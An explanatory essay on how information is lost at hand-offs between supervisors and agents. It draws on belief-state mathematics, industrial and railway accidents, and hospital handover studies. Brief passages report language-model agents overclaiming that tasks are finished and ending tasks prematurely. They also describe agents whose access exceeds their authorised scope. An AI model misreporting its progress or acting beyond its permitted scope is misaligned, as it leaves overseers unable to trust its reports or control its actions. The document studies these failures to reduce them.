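# Information failures at hand-offs between human supervisors and automated agents

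## What supervisors and agents each know at a hand-off

A hand-off is any point at which information, responsibility or control passes between a supervisor and an agent, between two agents, or between two people. The supervisor sets the task and answers for the result. The agent carries out the work and has some freedom in choosing the next step. An agent may be a contractor with a work order, a self-driving car, or a program that runs commands on a company's computers under the direction of a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it). A parent who leaves a child with a babysitter makes a hand-off, and so does a manager who asks a software agent to clear out old files overnight.

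Supervisors and agents each know only part of the situation. The supervisor tends to know why the job exists, what happened last week and who else is on site, while the agent can examine the wall, pipe or file directly. Each relies on messages from the other for the rest, and those messages can go missing, arrive too late or be wrong. It is hard to decide when an unsure agent should stop and ask a person, because the person may not know the answer and is sometimes relying on the same bad record that produced the bad instructions.

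### The basic terms

A decorator's job illustrates most of the vocabulary. Before she starts, the homeowner asks her to paint the kitchen, warns her about the dog and tells her to keep out of the study. This is her briefing, meaning what a worker or agent learns about the task, place, hazards and limits before starting. Her authorised scope is the work she has permission to do, including where, when and under what conditions. Here, that is painting the kitchen on Tuesday with the paint the owner chose. Her access is whatever she is technically able to reach or change. It is wider than her authorised scope because the front-door key also gets her into the study. Software agents can have the same gap on a larger scale, since a password for one folder may open every other folder on the machine.

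A decorator finds damp behind a cupboard. If she rings the owner instead of painting over it, she escalates, meaning she stops and passes the decision to the person who oversees the work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, an experimental study of language models, use the word in much the same sense, for deferring to a human. They add that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to escalate. A decorator who paints over the damp without thinking has still made that decision, and the owner will see only a clean wall.

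Handover is a narrower term than hand-off. It means passing unfinished work from an outgoing person or agent to an incoming one, as when a decorator falls ill and a colleague finishes the ceiling. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the goal is to communicate task-relevant information accurately and reliably. To do this well, the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange what they know, and the incoming staff cross-check the information as they assume responsibility. HSE includes both shift changes and handovers within a shift, for example from plant operators to maintenance staff.

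In a takeover, direct control passes from an automated system to a person. For example, a car steering itself along a motorway meets heavy rain, sounds a chime and hands the steering to the driver, who may not yet know what the problem is.

### Partial observation

An agent works under partial observation when it cannot determine from its observations which situation it is in. For example, a card player cannot see the other hands and has to reason from the cards already on the table, whereas a chess player can see every piece on the board.

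*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains the mathematics using the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot's movements are unreliable, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. After some wandering, it may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. The robot needs a list of the possible positions with a probability for each, because an average of them would be useless.

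Formally, the world is in one of a set of states, and the states are hidden, because the agent cannot see which one is the real one. What it gets is observations. A rule O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observation o when action a has brought the world into state s′, and a rule T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The agent's belief, b, assigns a probability to every state, and the probabilities add up to one. (The word carries no claim about minds. A belief in this sense is a column of numbers.) After each action and observation the agent computes a new belief, b′:

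b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of state s′ before the agent looked. Multiplying by O raises the relative probability of states under which the observation was likely and lowers that of the others. The division only makes the new probabilities add up to one again.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how an agent updates its belief about where it is, using a corridor of four squares. The agent recognises the goal, square 3, on arrival, but the other three squares look identical. A move east or west succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way; a move into an end wall leaves it where it was. The agent starts with a probability of one-third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and sees no goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal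 in sight, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. From failing to see the goal twice, the agent can infer that it is probably on square 4, at the east end.

The agent needs to track how likely each possible state is, not just which is likeliest, because its degree of uncertainty affects whether it should ask for help. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a lost agent may do best to ask for directions or read a map, and their framework treats these actions the same way as actions that change the world. Stopping to ask takes time, while driving on also provides information but sometimes leads to a crash. Escalating to a supervisor is therefore another action the agent can choose, by weighing the time it takes against the information it is expected to provide.

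The belief is a sufficient statistic. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that an agent with the correct belief needs nothing else from its history to act optimally. But finding the exactly optimal behaviour is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps, which makes it impractical for all but small problems, and with no limit on the steps, no algorithm can solve every case. Real agents therefore approximate it. A language-model agent need not store its belief as explicit numbers, and an observer may have to infer the belief from what the agent does.

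### A briefing as evidence

In this scheme, the agent treats a briefing as an observation. The briefing's weight depends on how much more likely a supervisor is to give it when it is true than when it is false. If supervisors are nearly always right, the agent should be nearly certain of what a supervisor tells it.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is in square 1, but a supervisor tells it that it is in square 4. The agent treats the supervisor as infallible, so it assigns a probability of one to square 4, heads west for the goal, and runs into the wall. When it doesn't find the goal, the only explanation its update formula allows is that the move slipped and it is still in square 4. It therefore tries again with the same certainty. Under the corridor's rules, it needs 110 moves on average to reach the goal, which it does by slipping the wrong way twice in a row. An agent with no briefing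 moves east from the same square and reaches the goal in two moves 81% of the time.

The misinformed agent would have recovered if it had kept a little doubt about its briefing. Suppose it had put 99 per cent on square 4 and split the remaining one per cent between squares 1 and 2. Over three moves west without finding the goal, the probability of square 4 would have fallen to 91, then 51, then 10 per cent, giving the agent good reason to turn round. Doubt only helps if the agent can also make an observation that comes out differently when the briefing is false. In the corridor, that observation is the goal's failure to appear.

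A missing briefing does not always leave an agent in doubt, because an agent can be unsure only among the possibilities it considers. If nobody mentions asbestos and the agent has never had cause to consider it, the agent will be as confident as if it had been falsely told there was none. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world works, an assumption that is apt to fail at a hand-off. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes language-model agents as working under partial observation, where trusting one noisy observation too much early on can affect later steps and lead to a confidently wrong outcome.

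### Two pipes

In other cases, the agent has no helpful observation. For example, a maintenance robot with a cutting tool and a language model choosing its steps has to cut a section out of pipe A. It has been told that pipe A is empty and pipe B is live, meaning that B holds flammable liquid under pressure. The pipes run side by side, and the agent's sensors cannot tell them apart because an empty pipe and a live one give the same readings from outside. The agent's authorised scope covers only pipe A, but it has access to both pipes because its cutter can reach either.

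In a fictional case that resembles a real refinery accident, a supervisor in a control room knows about the pipes from a record that the previous shift left. The automated agent can cut into the pipes, ask the supervisor, or make a safe stop, which means pausing the work in a state that does no further harm, without waiting for an answer. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* lists cutting into pipework that carries hazardous substances among the jobs that may need a written permit.

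Pipes A and B are each either empty or live, so there are four possible hidden states. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) describes a compact way to represent a belief about such states. A factored belief splits the state into variables and keeps separate probabilities for each, which here means one pair of numbers for pipe A and another for pipe B. If the briefing is false because somebody swapped the labels, which is an obvious possibility, then A is live exactly when B is empty, and two separate pairs of numbers cannot express that link.

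### The four transfers

Information passes from the supervisor to the agent, from the agent to its later self or another agent, from the agent to the supervisor, and from the supervisor back to the agent.

The supervisor's opening message is the briefing, and in dangerous work it often comes with a permit to work, a document that authorises a specified hazardous job under stated conditions. HSE's *Permits to work* requires the permit to cover who may do what work, within what time and with which precautions, and both those authorising the job and those doing it make declarations. The supervisor can still leave out a known hazard or the reason for an instruction. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, asks Claude in its published constitution to follow a business's reasonable instructions even without stated reasons, much as a new employee would. Its example is an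 airline's customer-service agent told not to discuss the weather, presumably so that nobody takes its remarks as a forecast of delays. This approach is sensible for most work, but an agent that has to guess the reason for an instruction will be slower to notice when it no longer applies.

A briefing can also leave out details of the request. Matsnev gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt without mentioning colour or size. He separates an agent's confidence in its next action from its uncertainty about the request, because the agent should take care when it has low confidence in the action and ask a question when the request is unclear. In the pipes example, the factual error in the briefing may prompt neither response, because the request is clear and the cut is easy.

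On long jobs, an agent also has to hand work over to its later sessions. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, its context window, and a day's work will not fit. Osmani's essay *Long-running Agents* uses a comparison from Anthropic to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The agent therefore leaves notes, but if it shortens "empty according to the log, not tested" to "empty", it unintentionally presents a guess as a fact. The new session cannot question the old one, so the exchange in HSE's three steps is reduced to reading, and the cross-check has to catch any errors in the notes. Agents also brief other agents. Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude model that directs other agents acts as their supervisor and should treat what they send back as information, never as orders. Any false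 statement in its own briefing reaches all of them.

The supervisor receives reports and questions from the agent. The reports can be false. Osmani writes that language models asked whether they have finished answer yes more often than they should. Reports can also leave out doubt, and a supervisor who hears of none cannot tell whether the agent was sure, was unsure but went ahead, or never considered the matter. Even a confidence score helps less than it seems to. Matsnev objects that a single number does not show whether the action is hard or the request is unclear.

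The supervisor's reply can arrive late or address a different question from the one the agent asked. It can also be wrong for the same reason as the briefing. For example, the briefing may say that pipe A is empty because the previous shift's record wrongly says so. When the agent asks whether the pipe is empty, the supervisor checks the same record and says yes. If the agent counts the briefing and the reply as separate evidence, it becomes more confident in a false claim. The reply may also not come from the supervisor, and Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic itself.

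DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set this difficulty aside by defining the human's preference as the correct answer. In their model, the only cost of escalating is the human's time and effort, and the agent should ask when its probability of being right falls below a threshold set by the costs. Defining the correct answer this way seems fair for one of their tasks, predicting which of two films a user would rate more highly, because the answer depends on the user's taste. It does not work for the contents of a pipe, which do not depend on anyone's preference.

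### How far evidence about people carries over

Much of the evidence about hand-offs comes from accidents among human workers. It is also relevant to machines because the information has the same structure. In both cases, a receiver gets a message about a hidden state and cannot check it. A human fitter and a robot can receive the same false briefing about pipe A before sawing, and the update formula is the same for both. An accident investigation can therefore show where a message to an automated agent may also fail.

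Research on human hand-offs cannot show how often an agent will fail at one, because human failures depend partly on fatigue, rank and training, which do not carry over to agents. A fitter at the end of a long shift may skim the permit because he is tired. Software does not tire, but it can look as if it does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks prematurely as its context limit approached. The engineers added context resets to the surrounding software, a fix that studies of shift length would not have suggested.

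Rank also affects people and agents differently. A junior fitter may keep quiet because the manager looks impatient. An agent has no job to lose, but it may still defer because developers aim for some deference in training; Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to treat a business's messages like those of a relatively trusted manager. As for skills, HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* relies on workers who understand the job and take the precautions their training covers, so a permit written for qualified fitters can leave out a good deal. With a language model, nobody can tell from a certificate which of the missing details it will fill in.

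Machines have weaknesses too. According to Anthropic, Claude often has limited context about the broader situation, cannot always verify claims or consult trusted colleagues, and may repeat an error across many conversations. A model with a wrong idea about permits might act on it at two hundred sites in one morning, whereas a fitter with the same idea would cut one pipe. Repetition also helps researchers, who can put the same kind of decision to a model hundreds of times, which nobody can do with refinery fires. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their models 250 scenarios under most conditions. The results may not hold for later models, however. Anthropic's engineers warn that assumptions about what a model cannot do go stale as models improve. The rate at which a model asks for help therefore needs to be measured again for each new model.

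## How briefings and shift handovers lose warnings about hazards

Suppose a fitter removes a valve from a pipe one afternoon, and the night shift must not use that pipe. For the warning to reach the night operator, the fitter has to write it down or tell somebody, the note has to be where the operator will look, they both have to understand it the same way, and the two shifts have to meet for long enough to discuss it. If each of these four steps works 95% of the time, and they fail independently, all four work about 81% of the time. In practice the failures occur together, because a rushed shift change spoils both the notes and the conversation.

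Staff can catch a lost warning during any of the three elements of a handover (preparation, exchange and cross-checking). HSE wants the exchange to be face to face and two-way, in speech and in writing, with its content based on what the incoming staff need to know. It also advises companies to finish maintenance within one shift where possible, and notes that planned maintenance featured in most of the accidents that followed failed shift handovers. The three elements are also a fair test of briefings before a new job. These briefings are not strictly handovers, but HSE regards many of the same principles as relevant to other safety-critical messages.

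### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people, including two from a rescue boat. Lord Cullen's public inquiry sat for 180 days, but most of the physical evidence was on the seabed. Its account of the first explosion therefore relies heavily on survivors' testimony and is the most likely explanation rather than a proven one.

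The platform separated condensate, a flammable liquid that is mostly propane, from its gas and pumped it into the oil line to shore. It had two pumps for this, one for duty and one on standby. That day pump B was running and pump A was down for maintenance, which the fitters had not yet started. The crew used the stoppage to remove and test pump A's relief valve, which lets pressure out before it can burst the pipework. The valve belonged one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, as Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* (2018), so its absence was not obvious to anyone at the pump. In its place the crew almost certainly fitted a blind flange, a plate that closes the open end of a pipe, but nobody tested it for leaks.

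The valve job and the pump job each had a permit, and neither permit mentioned the other. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) summarises what witnesses told the inquiry about how permits were filed. The control room kept live permits in pigeonholes, one for each area of the platform. Since the valve and the pump were on different levels, their permits would normally have gone into different pigeonholes. When the day shift ran out of time to refit the valve, the supervisor suspended its permit until morning and returned it to the control room, apparently during the shift handover. Suspended permits normally went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade. To find every open job on pump A, an operator would have had to search both rooms and guess which trade had done the work.

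The two shifts discussed the pump, but nobody mentioned the relief valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log had an entry about it, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report. The supervisor who suspended the permit had not told the operations staff where the job stood. The company's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site together and then sign off the permit. But the operators were busy with their own handovers at that hour, and maintenance staff had got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it on a desk. The lead operators did not go through suspended permits with each other at shift change.

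At about 9.45 that evening pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service but that nobody had begun work on it, so putting it back into service was a reasonable idea. A production supervisor collected pump A's permit and signed it off, and the maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. According to the inquiry, condensate then escaped from the loosely fitted flange. As little as 30 kilograms in half a minute was enough to cause the explosion at about ten o'clock.

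The pump's permit probably did harm by being accurate. It explained why pump A was out of service, so the operators had no reason to look for a second explanation. All three elements of the handover failed. The outgoing staff had not recorded the valve work and nobody raised it in the exchange, so neither the logs nor the conversation made up for the other's omission. Checking the pump's paperwork would only have confirmed what the night shift already believed.

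If a log does not mention a missing valve, an operator has some reason to think the valve is in place, but how much depends on how reliably operators record removals. To use invented figures, suppose that one in ten pumps down for maintenance has its relief valve off, and that the log never reports a valve missing when it is there. When the log has no entry, the chance that the valve is missing is about 1 in 180 if operators record 95 per cent of removed valves, and 1 in 19 if they record only half. Piper Alpha's operators often failed to log maintenance, and a staff member told the inquiry: "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on." An empty log there should not have reassured anyone much.

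Managers also assumed that all was well if they heard of no problems. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems, so management concluded, without an independent review, that it was working. Yet a rigger had died on the platform in September 1987 in an accident that exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the shift handovers. On the night of the disaster, managers on the connected platforms knew that something was wrong on Piper Alpha but assumed that they would be told if they needed to shut down. The explosion had cut communications. Two of the connected platforms, Tartan and Claymore, went on producing oil for 40 minutes to an hour, and some of it flowed back and fed the fire. Macleod and Richardson think that closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference, although nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time.

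### Texas City and Buncefield

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005, after a shift handover failed to convey how far the start-up of a processing unit had got. The start-up was a long procedure that ran across a change of shift. *Shift Handover*, an engineering conference paper by Ross, summarises the findings of the official US investigation. The night operator who had done the work left early and missed the handover, which was brief. The log entries were short and ambiguous, and the day shift misread them. The night shift had also not marked which steps it had completed, so the procedure itself did not show the day shift where to resume.

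Preparation and exchange both failed at Texas City, and BP had no rule on what its operators should tell each other at shift change. Ross makes a related point about the incoming side. People starting a shift can improve a handover by asking questions, but if nobody has logged the key facts they don't know what to ask. (Ross worked for a company that sells electronic logbooks, which is the remedy his paper recommends. His account of the accident does not depend on that.)

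At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London that exploded and burned in December 2005, the handover form was part of the problem. Three pipelines supplied the depot, but the form covered only one of them, and staff passed on information about the other two when they thought of it. Supervisors became confused about which tank was filling. The form also described only the state of the depot at the end of the shift, not what had happened during it. If a gauge sticks at noon and works again by six, such a form has no place to record the fault, and the next shift will trust the gauge. An AI agent that summarises its own history to free up space can drop such events in the same way.

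A conscientious supervisor could have filled in the Buncefield form perfectly and still failed to pass on the warning. The failure in preparation occurred when the form was designed, not on the night. HSE's advice to start from what the incoming staff need to know is aimed at this kind of mistake.

Keeping the same people on the job does not reliably solve the problem. Two operators on 12-hour shifts may hand the plant back and forth, which gives them a better chance of keeping a shared understanding of its condition. But if one of them passes on a wrong belief, the other may hand it back unchallenged 12 hours later, as Wilkinson and Lardner point out in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (2013). They count a handover as high-risk if it takes place during maintenance or a plant upset, after a long absence, while a safety system is out of action, or between an experienced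 person and a novice.

### Chiltern Green

Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway infrastructure, has listed bridge 127 at Chiltern Green in its hazard directory since December 1999. The bridge has restricted clearance, meaning there is too little room between the trains and the parapet for a person to stand safely. On 23 April 2024 a cable tester ran across it and stepped off the far end just as a train passed at 104 mph. A person on the bridge could see a train about three seconds before it arrived, but needed about eight seconds to cross.

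In *Track worker near miss at Chiltern Green, between Harpenden and Luton* (2025), the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the near miss to the planning of the work. The team had to test a cable with one end on each side of the bridge. The project engineer intended them to drive from the first end to a second gate, Luton Hoo and Cycleway South, and reach the other end by a path that avoided the bridge. But the engineer never wrote a plan of who should go where, and expected the team leader to work it out from several documents.

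The documents named the wrong gate. The engineer called the second gate "Copthall Road", after the road where people park to use it. The planner's software listed gates by their official names, so the planner chose the Copt Hall Road gate, which is on the opposite side of four running lines. The software also allowed only one entrance for each job, so the planner entered Copt Hall Road as the exit. The team leader realised that it was meant to be the second entrance, but ruled it out because it was on the wrong side of the tracks. The leader walked the team along the railway instead, checking equipment cabinets on the way.

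The team leader had two earlier chances to notice the mistake. The first was a briefing the engineer held in Sheffield on the Friday before, which the leader missed while travelling home from another job. Attending might not have helped, because the briefing covered how to test the cable, not how to reach it. The second was the safe work pack, the document that sets out how a team will stay clear of trains. The leader received it a week in advance and had to verify it, which took less than a minute, according to records. The company set aside no working time for these checks, and RAIB found that leaders normally gave packs for simple jobs only a cursory look.

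The pack also listed the bridge's restricted clearance, but the leader did not mention it in that morning's briefing or look it up on a tablet at the bridge. A train had just gone by, so the leader expected a gap before the next one, and the team crossed one at a time. Later the leader allowed the tester to go back alone for a break and advised them to be careful. The tester met the train on the return journey.

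By HSE's three elements, preparation was uneven, because the records had the hazard right but the route wrong. The exchange omitted both, and the cross-check was a formality. It is unclear whether the missing warning mattered. The team could see that the bridge was narrow, and the tester ran for that reason. RAIB rates the lack of a warning sign as only a possible cause. The lack of directions seems to have mattered more. RAIB considers it highly unlikely that the leader would have taken the team over the bridge if somebody had given them the intended route.

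RAIB asked the contractor to tell team leaders how to do the walking as well as the work, and made three other recommendations about warning signs. In February 2026, RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2026) still listed all four as awaiting a first response from the safety authority, so it doesn't show whether the organisations have acted. Meanwhile, a change to the railway's rule book has restricted walking alone near the track.

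### London Bridge

At London Bridge, 15 months later, two track workers had good written information and still ended up in front of a train (RAIB, *Near miss with track workers near London Bridge station, 30 July 2025*, 2025). Network Rail was closing part of the railway for maintenance that night, and the two workers had to place a red board at the limit of the closed section. At a junction called 7152 points, the line divides towards platform 6, which was inside the closure, and platform 7, which was still open to trains. The board belonged on the platform 6 branch, between the junction and the station.

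The worker in charge had qualified less than three months before and had never done this job at London Bridge. Travel problems made them over an hour late, so they got their briefing by phone instead of in person as planned. Their work pack included an aerial photograph marked with the right spot. The assistant, who knew the area, put the board down in the correct place, and the worker in charge phoned in to confirm that the protection was in position beyond 7152 points. The worker in charge then began to doubt the location and moved the board to the other side of the junction, onto track that trains to platform 7 were using. The assistant objected. The two were studying the pack when a train came round the curve at 19 mph, and the driver stopped before reaching them.

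The ambiguity of the word "beyond" may explain the move. On the railway, it refers to the direction in which trains normally run. Trains on this line run towards the station, so "beyond 7152 points" means the station side. But the workers had walked out from the station, and to somebody walking that way it suggests the far side of the junction, where the board ended up. RAIB warns about this ambiguity but does not state outright that the worker misread the word.

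Preparation was good, but the exchange was weaker than planned because, as RAIB notes, people at a briefing in person can examine the plans together and settle any doubts. The workers cross-checked while on a line open to trains, when they could have done so on the platform. Their phone report was true at 12.29 but no longer true by 12.37, when the driver reported the near miss.

### Reading a message back

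A read-back is the standard protection against mishearing. The receiver repeats the message, and the sender corrects any difference from what they meant. This takes a few seconds and catches a wrong number or a missing "not". But it checks only whether the receiver got the message right. If the sender is working from a false record, the receiver will repeat the error and the sender will confirm it. The sender is also unlikely to notice that the message omits something they never thought of.

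The Chiltern Green team's phone call after the near miss shows that a hazard can go unmentioned even when an instruction is read back correctly. A signaller told the team leader to stop work and leave the railway, and the leader repeated the instruction correctly. The signaller advised the team to go back to the gate they had come in by, and the leader agreed. Neither mentioned that bridge 127 lay between the team and the gate, and the signaller did not know exactly where the team was. About half an hour after the near miss, all three workers at that end of the cable crossed the bridge again with trains still running. Two trains were due within a few minutes of the crossing, but both happened to be late. The signaller told RAIB that they would have told the team to stay put if they had known it had no safe way back.

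Describing what they are about to do is more useful than having receivers repeat the message word for word. "We'll walk back over the bridge" would have given the signaller something to object to. A worker at London Bridge could repeat "beyond 7152 points" correctly and still put the board in the wrong place, whereas "between the junction and the platform" can be checked against the photograph. Ross reports that two operators at Texas City interpreted the same spoken message about routing a liquid differently, and one closed a control valve while the other opened it by hand. A word-for-word repetition might well have satisfied them both, but they would have discovered the contradiction if each had named the valve and its intended position.

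### What structured handovers achieve

Hospitals have produced the best measurements of handovers, because doctors hand over patients every day and medical errors are common enough to count. The best-known programme, I-PASS, is named after the five things each handover should contain: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor asks questions and sums up the case in their own words, as a form of read-back.

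*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared error rates across 10,740 admissions before and after nine North American hospitals introduced the I-PASS handover programme for trainee doctors in children's medicine. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23 per cent), and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 (30 per cent). Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, so the improvement did not come from longer conversations.

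The study's weak point is its before-and-after design. It had no comparison hospitals without the programme over the same period, so other changes at the time may have caused some of the improvement. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that patients were simply healthier in the second period but does not rule out some other safety effort at the same hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. Because the programme combined the checklist with training, observation and feedback, the result does not show how much the checklist would do alone.

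Starmer and colleagues later extended the I-PASS handover programme to 32 hospitals, and reports of harm connected with handovers fell by 47 per cent (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). But this was another before-and-after comparison, and it relied on clinicians' own reports. Parent and colleagues used a stronger design (*Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit*, 2018). They introduced a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units at staggered, randomly chosen times, so units still waiting served as a comparison. Clinicians were less likely to feel unprepared for a shift because of a poor handover, but the length of patients' stays did not change. Together, the studies make a good case that structured handovers lose less information, though the size of the benefit to patients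 is less certain.

Wilkinson and Lardner found no comparable trial when they reviewed the research on industrial handovers in 2013. They found little original work since an unpublished 1992 study by Lardner, which much of the later guidance draws on, including guidance for hospitals. They also describe Patterson's observations, published in 2004, of handovers in space shuttle operations, two nuclear power plants, and ambulance and rail dispatching. Patterson used these observations, interviews and earlier literature to draw up 21 strategies for a good handover. Observing experts is a sensible way to find candidate strategies, but it does not show which of the 21 prevent accidents.

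Wilkinson and Lardner conclude that industry's main failing is in applying what it already knows. That may be right, since none of the accidents above needed new research to prevent them. But most of what industry knows comes from investigations after something went wrong, and nobody has counted the equally poor handovers that ended without incident. RAIB's near-miss figures have the same gap, because they leave out teams who were just as badly briefed but met no train. Of 152 relevant near misses between 2019 and April 2024, five happened in places with restricted clearance, and RAIB repeatedly found workers who had no part in the planning and did not know the area.

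Major accidents are too rare for a single plant to measure whether a new handover form prevents them, but smaller losses may be frequent enough. Ross describes a 1996 study in which Brazier reviewed a week's log books and handover reports from an offshore platform and found 15 minor incidents, including three unplanned releases of oil or gas, as well as a separate set of human errors. Few events of this sort reached any other reporting system. A plant could compare its logs with what happened on each shift, before and after changing the form, and count how many such events the next shift never heard about.

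## When the authorised work is not the work being done

A permit can reach the right worker, complete and legible, and still not cover what that worker is about to do. This happens in four main ways. The permit may name the wrong place, so its precautions protect a spot where nobody is working. It may describe the wrong condition, for example by authorising a fitter to open a pipe recorded as empty when it is full. It may cover so many jobs that workers overlook the precaution meant for the one dangerous job among the routine ones. Or the permit may be right but the worker goes outside its limits, perhaps by stepping off a safe path.

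Each mismatch needs its own check. Reading a permit carefully may reveal that it names the wrong tunnel, but not that a pipe is full. Even a perfect permit is little help to someone who has gone beyond the work it authorises. Accidents often combine two or more of these mismatches.

### Bookham Tunnel

On British railways, a team's safe work pack does much of what a permit does. It often relies on a line blockage, in which a signaller closes a stretch of line for an agreed time. On 29 April 2025 three track workers were walking through Bookham Tunnel in Surrey, on a line they believed was closed, when a train came up behind them at 33 mph. Two of them got into alcoves in the tunnel wall. The third stood against the wall, which was little more than a metre from the train. The signaller had instead closed the line through Mickleham Tunnel, on another route nearby.

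RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Bookham Tunnel, Surrey* (2026) traces the error to a planner misreading a spreadsheet. Two telephones, one at each end of Bookham Tunnel, had been out of order since the previous year, and some train-detection equipment at Mickleham Tunnel also needed work. The planner had to copy these jobs by hand from Network Rail's maintenance database into the separate software that produces packs, and mistakenly put them all at Mickleham. The planner was busy that week, having just returned from leave to find that a major equipment failure had forced the cancellation of earlier work, which had to be replanned.

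The pack for the telephones therefore gave Mickleham Tunnel as the location and included arrangements for a line blockage there. But a comments section towards the back listed the actual jobs, including two telephone tests at Bookham Tunnel. Anyone who read both parts carefully could have found the mistake.

The planner checked the pack before sending it out and missed the contradiction. The team leader, who had to verify it next, did so five days later, along with a second pack for the job at Mickleham, and passed on the second only four minutes after the first. The packs were 40 and 39 pages long, so the leader spent at most about six seconds a page on the second. Leaders had no set time for verification, fitted it in when they could, and tended to skim packs for places they knew.

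Both packs went to a manager for authorisation. The manager saw the email after going home, knew that other teams had already arranged to send people, and authorised both packs from home that afternoon. Network Rail's standard required the manager to discuss each pack with the leader, which did not happen. The standard did not require the manager to check the details the planner had added about the work, which is where the pack mentioned Bookham.

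By the next morning another team had finished the job at Mickleham, so the leader knew that only the Bookham telephones remained. The leader usually read a pack closely just before a job or on the way to it, but this time spent the time before leaving on the testing handbook and then had to drive. At Bookham station, the leader briefed two colleagues from a pack for Mickleham Tunnel. Both were qualified to lead such a team. Neither questioned the arrangements, and both signed to confirm they had understood them.

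The signaller had the last chance to notice. The calls that morning contained clues to both locations:

| Time | Call | Clues to Bookham | Clues to Mickleham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.56 | A worker tests the west telephone, then rings by mobile | A button labelled for Bookham Tunnel flashes on the signaller's panel; the worker confirms the location | None |
| 10.57 | The worker tests the west telephone again | The call is on the Bookham Tunnel telephone | None |
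| 11.00 | The leader asks for the line blockage | The leader reports being "at Bookham" | The leader asks for the Down Portsmouth line and gives the booking number |
| 11.12 | The signaller grants it | None | The signaller reads out the limits of the blockage |
| 11.15 | The leader gives it up and mentions work on a lineside telephone | The telephone work, indirectly | The leader refers to the Down Portsmouth line |
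| 11.23 | The leader tests the east telephone | The leader mentions Bookham Tunnel and calls from its telephone | None |
| 11.29 | The leader asks for the same blockage again | None | The leader refers to the Down Portsmouth line |
| 11.39 | The signaller grants it | None | The signaller confirms the same limits |

The Down Portsmouth line runs through Mickleham Tunnel, but the team was on the Down Bookham. The signaller heard these clues across three-quarters of an hour while dealing with four other closures, which made the conflict harder to spot than it is in a table. Network Rail had recently assessed the signaller's workload, but it did so on a Wednesday, and Tuesdays were busy on that panel.

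The team had already walked through the open tunnel once, after the 11.12 call, but no train came because none was timetabled on that line at the time. The second time, a train was on its way. At 11.46 the leader rang to give up the blockage and mentioned that a train had passed. The signaller asked about the limits. The leader gave them and added that the team was at Bookham Tunnel, and the signaller replied that those were the limits for Mickleham. Both had known enough to find the error for some time, but they had not compared the limits with the team's location.

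### Comparing two copies of one record

Before granting the blockage, the signaller checked its limits by reading them out, and they matched the leader's form. But the signaller's form came from the same booking, so the two would have matched even if the booking was wrong. RAIB found that when the signaller was busy, the main check was comparing a caller's details with the paperwork.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that one pack in 200 names the wrong tunnel. The two copies always agree, so a match between them leaves the chance of a wrong tunnel at 1 in 200. Now suppose the signaller asks the caller to read out the name on the nearest telephone and compares that with the form. Because this name does not come from the pack, the comparison can expose an error in the pack. If it exposes 95 per cent of wrong packs and never raises a false alarm, a match lowers the chance of a wrong tunnel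 to about 1 in 4,000.

The earlier checks at Bookham had more value than the comparison of forms, because the pack contradicted itself and a careful reader could have noticed. If the pack had been wrong throughout, even careful readers would have missed the error. The leader was the only checker at the tunnel with the pack, and could have compared the location it gave with the actual site.

Someone still has to compare the authorised work with the work being done. In November 2024 a team stood on an open line near Morton Junction, on the route between Chesterfield and Nottingham, while the signaller held trains about seven miles to the south. According to RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Morton Junction, 27 November 2024* (2025), the planners had swapped the work planned for two days, but someone failed to save the change to the schedule. The leader went to the location in the schedule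 with a valid pack for a different junction. In the call to the signaller, the leader gave Morton Junction as the location and read out signal numbers from the pack. The signaller repeated both and wrote the place name on the form, but neither noticed that the signals were somewhere else. The team got clear about two seconds before a train passed at 78 mph.

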